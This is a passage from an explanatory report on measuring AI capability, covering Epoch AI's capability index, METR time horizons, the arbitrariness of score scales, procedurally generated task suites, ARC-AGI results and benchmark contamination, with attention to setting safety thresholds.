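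1. Set the difficulty of test 1 at 0. Model A is then at 2 and model B at 0.
2. Model A scored 50% on test 2, so the difficulty of test 2 is also 2.
3. Model C is 1 unit below test 2, which puts it at 1.

Model C ranks above model B, even though C's only score is lower than B's and the two models took no test in common. The fit also predicts the missing scores, 73% for C on test 1 and 12% for B on test 2.

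The comparison between B and C depends on A's scores. If A had scored 73% on test 1, then A and test 2 would both be at 1, and C would tie with B at 0. So if the answers to test 1 had been in A's training data, C's rating would be too high, even though C never took that test. The comparison also depends on the slopes. If test 2 had a slope of 0.5, a score of 27% would put C about 2 units below it, and C would again tie with B. Four scores are too few to estimate a slope, which is one reason the real index needs many models with several benchmarks in common.

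With that many links, a single bad score has much less effect. But Epoch AI warns that a model's value may still shift slightly when new results for other models come in, even if its own scores have not changed.

### Data and forecasts

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method behind the index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four fifths of the possible model-benchmark pairs had no score. They used ordinary least squares, with a small penalty on extreme values, and set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old common-sense benchmark, at zero. On this scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60, GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 and GPT-5 scored 2.65.

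One number per model reproduced the scores fairly well, accounting on average for 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Claude models did better than their capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues treat these differences as weak evidence that companies optimise for different things, in line with Epoch AI's "Claudiness" component.

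The best models improved by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. That is about 13 ECI points a year if the current scale is anchored to the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Ho and colleagues extended the trend to October 2028 and got a capability of 4.4, or roughly 190 on the ECI scale.

They also tested this kind of forecast on past data. A line drawn in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's models. They chose that date as a hard case because the first reasoning models were about to appear, and reasoning models set every record after October 2024. The small error is encouraging, but one episode can't show how accurate the method would be after a larger change.

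Two features of the fit matter for setting a threshold on the index. The difficulty of the newest benchmarks is uncertain and probably too high, since few models do well on them and most scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve. Yet these benchmarks will determine how the next models score on the index. The fit also treats each benchmark as a single item, however many questions it contains. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight. The index therefore has weights, like any other average, and they depend partly on how designers divide their questions into benchmarks.

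### Time horizons

An ECI value has no meaning by itself. METR's time horizon avoids this problem by expressing difficulty in human working time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. METR then runs each model on each task, usually six times, and fits a logistic curve:

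ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − b × log₂ t,

where p is the chance of success and t is the task's length. The 50% horizon is the length at which p is one half, which works out as 2^(a/b). Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and b is 1. Its predicted success rate is 95% on 15-minute tasks, 73% on one-hour tasks and 12% on eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is 46 minutes.

METR's time-horizon method uses nearly the same curve as Epoch AI's index, the ECI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes METR's method as item response theory with an outside scale attached. The ECI estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the scores, so it can combine many kinds of tests, but its units are abstract. METR bases difficulty on how long tasks take people, which makes its unit easier to interpret but limits it to tasks that people have timed.

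The same proportional increase in human task time can mean different increases in difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models, letting difficulty for AI rise with human time along a flexible curve instead of METR's straight line. The curve predicted held-out results better. It was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

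The human times are also imprecise. METR lacked usable timings for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate for those. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would multiply or divide them by 2.3, so a reported horizon of 10 hours could be anything from about 4 to 23. Counting the people who failed would raise horizons by 28 to 47%. A rule based on the growth rate would therefore be more reliable than one based on a number of hours. The growth rate could also be wrong if METR's stronger professionals tended to get the harder tasks, but this possible bias remains untested.

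A horizon is an average across tasks, so a model with a two-hour horizon does not necessarily have an even chance on each two-hour task. GPT-5 has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An attacker would care whether the harmful task was one the model always completes, which we cannot tell from the average.

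The strongest models are now the hardest to measure. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR still marks any result above 16 hours on that suite as unreliable. Cotra explains that there are few very long tasks, and that the times humans need to complete them are more often guesses.

In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues published new time horizons and METR's own capability index, the MCI. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, one of the new tasks that call for judgment. Reinforcement learning has helped most where a computer can check the answer, and it is harder to use where success is ill-defined or takes months to confirm. A longer suite alone would not solve the measurement problem, because progress on checkable tasks may not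 carry over to the others.

ECI scores can be converted into time horizons, which is useful because the ECI is inexpensive and covers many models. Ho and colleagues found that capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Their formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of about three hours, close to METR's measurement. But the converted horizons apply to tasks like METR's, which are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and METR expects horizons for other work to differ by orders of magnitude. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons converted from ECI scores with those OpenAI and Google report for research inside their own companies. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as the reported ones. Some of that gap may come from extrapolating the formula beyond the models it was fitted to, but another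 likely cause is that the companies' research is messier than METR's tasks.

### What the distances mean

The best models' ECI scores have risen roughly linearly, while their time horizons, measured in hours, have grown exponentially. These are mostly the same trend on different scales, since about 5 ECI points corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon when Epoch AI launched the index.

How large a capability gain looks depends heavily on the scale used. Cotra puts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about 5 hours and that of Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12. If hours measured capability directly, the 7-hour increase would be a bigger advance than all progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. At 5 ECI points per doubling of the time horizon, the same increase would be about 6 points, or half a year of ordinary progress.

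Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear. In theory, going from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150, although Epoch AI adds that other things people care about need not rise in proportion. The benchmark scores do not establish even the first claim, because the equal spacing comes from the choice of the logistic curve. To see this, replace each capability C with E = e^C and each difficulty D with F = e^D. The formula becomes

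score = E^α / (E^α + F^α),

and it predicts exactly the same score for every model on every benchmark. No benchmark result could favour one version over the other. In the earlier example, models B, C and A were at 0, 1 and 2, so the two gaps were equal. On the new scale they are at 1, 2.7 and 7.4, and the second gap is nearly three times the first. Only the order is the same.

Psychologists know this problem from IQ, where the difference between 85 and 100 equals the difference between 130 and 145 because the test designers scaled the scores that way. Replacing the logistic curve with a slightly different one would leave most of the ECI chart looking the same. This is weak support for the distances between scores, because the chart would also look much the same if it used only the models' rank order, which correlates with their ECI scores at about 0.97.

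This objection matters less for a fixed threshold. If a rule applies to every model above 160, stretching the scale moves the models and the threshold together, so each model stays on the same side. A threshold needs a stable order of models, and refitting the index is the greater risk to that order. New benchmarks and scores shift existing values, and Epoch AI says it may revisit the two anchors. A model near the threshold could cross it even though nobody had changed or retested it. A regulator could avoid this by freezing one version of the fit, but the frozen benchmarks would soon saturate. The regulator could instead name a reference model and apply the rule to any model that ranks above it. That would remove the arbitrary number, but adding benchmarks could still reverse the order of two models with different strengths.

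Safety margins and forecasts are more fragile because they depend on distances along the scale. "Stop 5 points short of the dangerous level" has no stable meaning if 5 points can represent different amounts of ability at different places. Forecast dates can also change with the choice of scale. Suppose three models released a year apart score 0, 1 and 2, and the threshold is 4. A straight line through those scores reaches the threshold in two more years. On the exponential scale, a straight line through the last two models takes about ten. The first forecast is more believable if past progress has been linear on the first scale, as it roughly has been on the ECI. That is a reason to extend the trend, but it doesn't show that equal increases in score bring equal increases in danger.

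### Has progress accelerated?

Ho and colleagues tried to use the index to detect sudden acceleration. Their method fits two straight lines to the scores of the record-setting models, estimates from the data where the lines join, and reports an acceleration if the second line is at least twice as steep as the first. They tested it on simulated data. With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of speed within two or three months if all models had accelerated. But it also reported an acceleration in 38% of the simulations in which nothing had changed, and in up to 54% under some conditions.

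A false-alarm rate of 38% limits what anyone can conclude from an alarm. If there is a 20% chance beforehand that progress has doubled in speed, and the method never misses a real doubling, an alarm raises that chance to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.38), or about 40%. That would justify a closer look but not a halt, and Ho and colleagues recommend the method only for flagging cases to investigate.

On the real data, the lines met in April 2024. The slope was 0.352 units per year before that point and 0.689 after it, a ratio of 1.95, which is just below the alarm threshold. METR's time horizons also began growing faster that year.

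The arbitrary spacing of the scale does not by itself explain this break. Smoothly stretching the scale can create or remove a gradual curve, but it multiplies the slopes just before and just after the join by the same amount, so their ratio stays the same and a sharp corner remains. However, a change in the benchmarks could produce a corner, and the benchmarks did change at about the same time. Designers aim benchmarks at what current and near-future models find difficult, so the tests change along with the models. Many new benchmarks arrived from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, and their slopes were on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of earlier benchmarks.

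Steeper benchmarks could make progress appear to accelerate when it hasn't. If a benchmark's true slope is 1.5 and a model gains one unit of capability, the logarithm of its odds of success rises by 1.5. A fit with the slope fixed at 1 would put the gain at 1.5 units. The ECI estimates the slopes, which should remove most of this error, but estimating them requires assuming that every benchmark has the same S-shaped curve, shifted and stretched. Real benchmarks follow that shape only approximately.

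Time horizons may contain a similar join, because METR's suite combines very short tasks with longer ones that take many steps. Suppose a model succeeds at 90% of single steps and its successor at 95%. On a task with ten such steps, their success rates would be 35% and 60%. The longer tasks magnify the difference, and the leading models moved from the short tasks to the long ones around the time of the apparent acceleration. If so, the agreement between the two measures is weaker evidence of a real acceleration than it seems, because both could have the same flaw.

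The artefact explanation is plausible but far from established. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a speed-up on three metrics but not on WeirdML. The WeirdML result fits the artefact explanation, since a single benchmark has no joins. But Epoch AI has only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a break reliably. It also notes that WeirdML's tasks are done without outside tools, and that companies have not recently focused on such tasks. Epoch AI cautions that the three metrics are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies have pushed hardest and a computer can check the answers. Progress there could have sped up while other abilities continued to improve at the old pace.

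In November 2026, METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought that AI assistance had probably caused much of the gain, but had no decisive evidence. An index can show that scores have started to rise faster, but finding the cause requires evidence from inside the company, and METR could not publish most of that evidence.

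### More than one ability

A single capability score also cannot capture how people compare with models, because which does better depends on the benchmark. Most people find ARC-AGI's puzzles easy but do little better than guessing on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Many models do well on GPQA but poorly on ARC-AGI.

As a partial remedy, Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, all on the general scale. A model with a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160 does as well in mathematics as one would expect from a model with a general score of 160. The cyber index includes many benchmarks that the general index leaves out. That matters for safety because, as Epoch AI acknowledges, a highly specialised model may get a low general score despite being very capable in its own field.

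An extension of the index from August 2026 goes further and gives every test-taker four abilities. Each benchmark has its own weights, w₁ to w₄, and the score depends on the weighted sum:

score = σ(w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + w₃θ₃ + w₄θ₄ − d),

with an adjustment for guessing. Each θ is one of the abilities and d is the benchmark's difficulty. The test-takers include nine human groups, from average people to committees of experts. The fit produces four dimensions, whose labels come from the benchmarks that weigh most heavily on them:

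| Dimension | Position of the best models in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Abstract puzzles | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Probably above every human group |
| Long tasks done as an agent | About level with a skilled generalist |
| Older question-answering tests | Unknown, because nobody has run these tests on them |

"Human-level" therefore has a different meaning on each dimension, and a threshold would have to specify which meaning it used. The science dimension is the most relevant to weapons because the benchmarks that define it include multiple-choice tests of hazardous biology and chemistry. On the chemistry test, the best model scored 81% and the experts 43%. But these tests mainly reward broad recall, and making a chemical takes more than knowing many facts about chemistry.

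The four-dimensional version predicts left-out scores much better than a single number does, but it is less certain than the table suggests. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, and without extra assumptions, different runs of the fit produce two different sets of dimensions. The fit becomes more stable only with the added assumptions that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that each new model in a series probably improves on the last. Even then, four runs out of ten reach a different solution, which moves the human groups on the agent dimension and shifts by months or years the dates when models are forecast to overtake them.

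The weighted sum is also awkward for judging danger because it lets a strong ability make up for a weak one, which does not happen in a threat scenario with bottlenecks. An attacker with a 90% chance of getting the design right and an independent 10% chance of completing the practical work has a 9% chance of doing both. One version of the model multiplies abilities in this way, but there were too few scores to fit it reliably.

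## Procedurally generated task suites

Capability indices mostly rely on benchmarks with fixed lists of tasks. These benchmarks saturate, and their answers can end up in training data. Procedural generation deals with both problems by producing new tasks on demand. The AIQ test generated environments by stringing random commands together, but many of them made no sense to people. Most generators start from a kind of task that people recognise, such as a maze, a logic puzzle or a damaged database, and vary the details.

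### From seed to score

A template or grammar defines which tasks a generator can produce. A number called the random seed determines every random choice, so the same seed always gives the same task. A difficulty setting controls features such as board size or the number of steps. A solver computes the correct answers in advance, or a checker tests the model's answer. A filter removes broken tasks.

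Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondBench*, apply this design to reasoning puzzles for language models. One is the N-queens puzzle, in which the player places n queens on an n × n chessboard so that no two share a row, column or diagonal. A single task might go through these steps:

1. The difficulty setting allows boards from 4 to 12 squares wide, and the program picks 4.
2. The seed adds a constraint, that one queen must stand on the second square of the top row.
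3. The solver looks for every way to complete the board. An empty 4 × 4 board has two solutions, and only one of them has a queen on that square, so this task has one correct answer.
4. The filter checks that at least one solution exists. If the seed had put the queen in a corner, there would have been none, and the program would have skipped the task.
5. The program describes the puzzle in words, sends it to the model, picks out the positions from the reply and compares them with the solver's list. The model gets 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

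The model's score is its average over many such tasks. When a puzzle has several solutions, Srivastava and colleagues accept any of them. They also leave out puzzles whose answers would be too long for the model to write.

Raising the difficulty setting does not always make a task harder in the way an evaluator intends. In the Tower of Hanoi, another of their puzzles, the player moves a stack of disks between pegs, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The standard version with n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so eight disks take 255 moves and ten take 1,023. But the same short procedure solves every size, so adding disks mainly tests whether a model can follow it for longer without a mistake.

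*MACEval* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) raises the difficulty during the test. At each level, a second model gives the tested model ten questions, and the test ends when the tested model gets none right. The score is the sum of the accuracies at each level, so a model that gets 100%, 60%, 20% and then 0% scores 1.8. On one arithmetic task, GPT-4o scored 1.7 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 7.2. Such a scale has no maximum score, so it need not saturate, but someone still has to decide how much harder to make each level.

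### Procgen and XLand

An early reason for using generators was that game-playing agents tended to memorise their games. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, 16 simple video games from OpenAI. A program lays out each game's levels, chooses the graphics and decides where and when things appear. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on 100 to 100,000 levels of a game, then tested them on new levels. With small training sets, almost all the agents did much better on the familiar levels than on the new ones. Agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap.

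In a second experiment, the agents trained on a fixed sequence of levels. They became competent at the first several, but when Cobbe and colleagues shuffled the levels, the agents' performance showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. This is strong evidence for testing on fresh instances, but the test levels still came from the same game as the training levels, so the experiment doesn't show whether mastering one game gives an agent any advantage in another.

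DeepMind's XLand, from 2021, generates the games as well as the levels. A program assembles a three-dimensional arena from tiles and scatters cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs around it. It builds goals from a small set of relations (near, on, holding, seeing), which it can negate and join with "and" or "or". One goal might be to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. Other players in the arena have their own goals, which may conflict with this one.

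DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) reports that the final agents had played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) reports that the best agent earned some reward in 95% of the test tasks, and that people could not do the remaining ones either. This is a low bar, because one successful moment in a two-minute game was enough to earn reward. The agent did better on a set of hand-written games, where it achieved at least 65% of the best possible score. With about half an hour of further training, agents could learn complex new tasks that agents starting from scratch often failed to learn.

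One of the handmade games was hide and seek, which the agents had not played in training. XLand's grammar can still express it in one line, because the seeker's goal is to see the opponent and the hider's goal is for the opponent not to see it. The agents had therefore generalised to a new combination of familiar parts. That is an achievement, but nothing in XLand tests whether an agent can read or do arithmetic. The designers had to extend the generator to get more varied behaviour from objects in the next version. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes the new "production rules", which can, for example, make a pair of objects disappear.

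DeepMind adjusted the scores for each task and called one agent better than another only if it did better at every percentile, from its worst tasks to its best. DeepMind decided against a simple average because it would treat every generated task as equally interesting and give more weight to tasks that offered more reward. DeepMind's method avoids some arbitrary weights but leaves many pairs of agents unranked, so it could not take the place of a single score with a threshold.

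### Suites for language models

BeyondBench has 44 tasks. The 29 easy ones involve arithmetic, counting and simple statistics, the five medium ones involve finding the next term in a sequence, and the ten hard ones include Sudoku, logic grids and graph colouring. The medium and hard tasks come in 117 variations. Srivastava and colleagues tested 101 models, running each evaluation three times. On the hard tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 56%, Qwen2.5-72B 33% and Llama 3.3 70B 27%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and today's would score much higher.

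The scores also depended on whether models could use tools. Without them, overall accuracy fell by about 17% for GPT-5 and 44% for its smallest version, GPT-5 nano. This is probably because a model that can run code can write its own solver, and the benchmark's design guarantees that one exists. Allowing tools therefore turns a test of working carefully by hand into one that is partly about programming, and an evaluator who wants a single score has to decide which ability matters.

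People wrote BeyondBench's templates, so its tasks vary only in ways those people thought of. A language model can write the templates instead. In *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's o1 to invent and program 1,000 two-player games, which cost $1,162. They trained an opponent for each game by having a program play against itself. The tested models read the rules and played 30 rounds of each game. GPT-4o won 9% of the rounds, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 10% and o1 itself 36%. Testing o1 cost $2,547, more than twice as much as writing the games.

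Only 126 of the 1,000 games survived the filters. Some crashed or never ended. Others needed too much computation, which ruled out many word games because the number of possible moves explodes with the number of letters. Verma and colleagues also dropped games in which no version of the trained opponent could reliably beat another, since they wanted proof that a player could win. The filters removed some kinds of game far more often than others:

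| | Share of the 1,000 games | Share of the 126 survivors | Approximate survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number games | 20.3% | 36.7% | 23% |
| Combat games | 31.1% | 9.4% | 4% |

Arithmetic counts for almost four times as much as combat, though nobody chose that ratio. The filters set much of the weighting, and Verma and colleagues think number games survived more often because they are the easiest to program. Passing the filters also doesn't guarantee that a game is sound. Verma and colleagues checked ten of the surviving games by hand and found all ten correct, but that result is compatible with faults in as many as a quarter of the games.

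Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *AI GameStore*, deliberately give more weight to the games that people create and enjoy, because they want to test models on those. They contrast this with universal distributions, which give most of their weight to games that nobody would want to play. They started with 7,500 titles from Apple's App Store and Steam, kept popular ones that suited short tests, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write simplified versions of 100 of them. Human players then suggested corrections. Each game took about half an hour to make. Ying and colleagues keep 90% of the games private and plan to continue adding new ones.

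Ying and colleagues gave 106 people two minutes with each of ten games. Seven models got the same amount of game time, but the game paused every second while they chose their next moves. The best model reached 8.5% of the median human score. The models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are now old, but the scoring method is still instructive. The paper used a geometric mean, which multiplies scores together and so drops sharply when a model fails some games, and it counted any score below 1% as 1%. A model that failed completely at 35 games and reached 25% of the human score on the other 65 would get 8.1%, compared with an ordinary average of 16.6%. If failures counted as 0.1% instead, its geometric mean would be 3.6%.

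The selection also excluded games that take longer than a few minutes or need specialised knowledge. This makes the comparison with people fairer, but evaluators worry most about a dangerous model's ability to carry out long projects and use expert knowledge.

### Chollet's measure and the ARC-AGI series

Test designers can also make tasks by hand and keep them secret. The best-known example is ARC-AGI, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Chollet argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can give a system almost any skill with enough practice data or built-in knowledge. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. By this definition, if two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same level at an unfamiliar task, the one that needed less experience is more intelligent. The foundation behind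 the benchmark, ARC Prize, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

In the first two versions of ARC-AGI, the test-taker sees a few examples of coloured grids changing according to a hidden rule and has to apply the rule to a new grid. The third, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small games without instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do and what the goal is. According to *Schema* (2026), 25 of the games are public, ARC Prize uses 55 for its own evaluations, and 55 are for competitions. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the design rule for every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI". Designers who follow this rule favour tasks that current models do badly, so a low score on a new version exaggerates the overall gap between models and people.

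ARC-AGI-3 measures experience by counting actions. For each level that a model completes,

score = (human actions ÷ model's actions)²,

up to a maximum of 115%. In an example from *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a person needs 10 actions and a model 100, so the model scores 1%. Later levels carry more weight. To set the human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who finished each level. A human score of 100% therefore does not mean that a typical person finishes every game.

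Model scores rose from almost zero to perfect within a few months. The first row below comes from ddxgz's *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, and the others come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

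GPT-6.2 also scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that most systems had stayed below 20% on ARC-AGI-1 until 2024. Contest entrants with far less computing power now score nearly as high. The winner of the 2025 contest scored 24% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in December 2026 and the best reached 91.25%. The benchmark saturated even though keeping the puzzles secret had kept their answers out of training data.

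Some of the jump between July and September came from the test setup. In July OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) complained that the official harness, the software that connects a model to the games, made GPT-5.6 forget its earlier reasoning. ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the following scores for a single model on the same hidden games:

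| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

An 80% threshold would have flagged Astra with one harness but not the other. Chollet told The Decoder that general-purpose settings are acceptable if they are open to every customer, but that harnesses built for the benchmark are not. He conceded that different settings for different companies create a "potential parity issue". The harness that brings out the most ability is more relevant to a safety test, because an attacker would use it.

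The 99.9% result cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game they completed. But at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 52% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from AI, and says the result is not proof of AGI.

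It is less clear whether Astra learns more efficiently than people in Chollet's sense. His definition takes prior knowledge and earlier experience into account, but the score counts only actions within a game. A model that had played a million similar games in training would need few actions to work out the next one. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) makes the related point that comparing a model's actions with people's describes its behaviour but doesn't establish what ability produces it.

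Hidden tasks are still useful because an outsider cannot tell from a score on public tasks alone how much of it is due to exposure to those tasks. In late July, an entry on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* reached 100% on the 25 public games at a cost of $2,986, when the best official score on hidden games was 30%. The entry used an elaborate harness, so exposure to the public games may not explain the whole difference.

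### Training on the generator

A task generator can produce so many instances that memorised answers become almost useless. If a task has 10¹⁵ possible instances, a training set of 10¹² problems has at most about a one in a thousand chance of containing a particular test item. Srivastava and colleagues claim protection only against this kind of memorisation. They regard learning a general method from similar problems as the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

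That is reasonable for a test of Sudoku, but it causes trouble when the score is supposed to represent general ability, because anyone with the generator can produce unlimited practice material. SeqCoder, the small model trained on artificial number sequences, is one example. *Endless Terminals* (Gandhi, Garg and colleagues, 2026) provides a more practical one. It presents a generator of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands, such as sorting log files or repairing a configuration. A language model writes each task, sets up the computer environment and writes the tests for success. Gandhi and colleagues produced 3,255 tasks and used them to train three small models. The table shows success rates before and after training, first on new tasks from the same generator and then on the human-written Terminal-Bench 2.0.

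| Model | Same generator | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 4.0% → 18.2% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 10.7% → 53.3% | 2.2% → 3.4% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion, already tuned for such work | 42.6% → 59.0% | 1.1% → 6.7% |

The gains carry over to Terminal-Bench to some extent, as Gandhi and colleagues emphasise. But Qwen2.5's success rate on fresh generated tasks became five times as high, while on Terminal-Bench it solved only about one more task out of 89. One would expect smaller gains on Terminal-Bench because it is much harder, but an evaluator who saw only the generated tasks would still have badly overestimated the improvement. Those tasks were all new to the model, so testing on fresh instances would not have prevented this error.

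Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, got much better transfer from longer and more carefully built tasks. Their generator creates a complete, correct world, such as a shop's customers, products and sales. It writes this world to ordinary files, then damages the files according to a recorded plan. The model has to repair them. Because the program keeps the undamaged version, it can mark the result exactly and give credit for partial progress. Hu and colleagues also try 14 ways of cheating on each task and accept the task only if all of them score zero.

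The tasks were designed to cover the computing and mathematics part of a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam. After training, a model with 27 billion parameters solved 28% of that part within five attempts, matching GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Its first-attempt success rate also rose by 56% and 150% on parts of two newer Terminal-Bench versions that the training had not targeted. So practice on generated tasks can produce skills that transfer to other tasks. But matching Astra on this part does not make the small model as capable as Astra. Qwen3.8-27B, the model it started from, scored 42.4% on ARC-AGI-2 in August, while GPT-6 scored 95.0% in September.

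Keeping the generator secret would prevent direct practice on it, but would also stop outsiders from checking it for faults and hidden weights. A developer could still build a similar generator from a general description of the test, much as Hu and colleagues built theirs around someone else's benchmark.

### Range and number

Designers often advertise how many instances a generator can produce, but more instances mostly make the score more precise. If a model succeeds on half of all the tasks a generator can make, testing it on 100 of them gives a standard error of 5 percentage points, and testing it on 10,000 reduces that to half a point. Neither test provides direct evidence about tasks the generator can't produce.

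A suite can also generate many tasks that differ very little. BeyondBench labels the three pegs in the Tower of Hanoi with letters. There are 15,600 ways to assign three different letters to the pegs, so every puzzle has that many versions, but a player who can solve one version can solve the others.

Filtering can remove the hardest tasks from a suite. Gandhi and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 attempt each task 16 times and discarded the roughly half that it never completed. Some of the discarded tasks were broken, but others may have been too hard for o3, and this method does not separate the two. By late 2026 the remaining tasks were easy. Hu and colleagues found that Gemini 3.6 Flash, which is not a top model, completed 83% of them at the first attempt. A safety evaluator who filtered tasks this way would risk discarding the ones that only a dangerously capable model could do.

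### Generating dangerous tasks

Cyberattack tasks are well suited to procedural generation because the evaluator can build the target. For example, a program could generate capture-the-flag exercises by using a seed to set up a network of five computers, plant one of 20 known types of flaw and hide a random string on the last machine. The checker only has to compare the submitted string with the hidden one. The network runs real software, so the exercises test real attack skills, although the network may be simpler than a company's.

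Existing task suites come close to this. Hu and colleagues' generator covers security and forensics among its seven fields, and Gandhi and colleagues include security scanning among their task types, but neither suite is designed to test dangerous attacks.

The imagined program could produce billions of networks but would plant only 20 types of flaw. Evaluators worry most about attackers who find previously unknown flaws. They could test for this ability by putting unaltered software on the machines and seeing whether a model gets in. The checker would work just as well, but if every model failed, evaluators couldn't tell whether the software was secure or the models were too weak.

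Checking only the result also misses how the model achieved it. Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science*, observe that most interactive tests score the final outcome, although two attempts can reach the same outcome with very different levels of risk. A model that sets off every alarm on the network would score the same as one that goes unnoticed, though a real defender would probably stop only the first. Designers could add alarms and subtract points for triggering them, but the score would then depend on how realistic the alarms were.

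A more serious problem is that publishing such a generator would let anyone with enough computing power train a model to carry out realistic attacks. Endless Terminals and TEV show that a good supply of automatically marked tasks can also be used to train better models. Evaluators would therefore have to guard the generator as closely as they guard dangerous models.

In biology, a program can check only parts of the work. It could grade questions with known answers, or run screening software on the results of a DNA design task like Anthropic's. It cannot determine whether a modified virus would spread, or whether a novice following the model's instructions could grow it. A simulated laboratory would not solve this, because it would contain only the biology its programmers already understood. A wrong prediction about a new organism might earn full marks if the simulator contained the same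 error.

The definitive test of laboratory skills would be an experiment, but nobody should run one for the most dangerous cases. Uplift trials with harmless organisms are too slow and expensive to produce a thousand new test instances overnight. A suite of generated tasks will therefore tend to weight cyber skills much more heavily than laboratory skills, because a computer can grade cyber tasks.

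## How scores are inflated and held down

Uneven weights distort a general score even when everyone tests honestly, and the individual results that go into it can also be wrong. Leaked questions, faulty marking and selective reporting make some results too high. Others are too low because testers didn't elicit the model's best performance. Much of this happens without any intent to deceive.

### Leaked questions and targeted practice

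Contamination inflates a score when a model has trained on the test's questions. Developers delete exact copies from their training data, but reworded versions can remain. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for these near-duplicates in the training data of Olmo 3, which its developers publish. They searched 1% of the pretraining data and all the later training data. They found near-duplicates of about 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of programming-contest questions, and of every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. They then tried the filters that several developers have described. Together, these removed 11% of the CodeForces near-duplicates and less than 1% of the MBPP ones.

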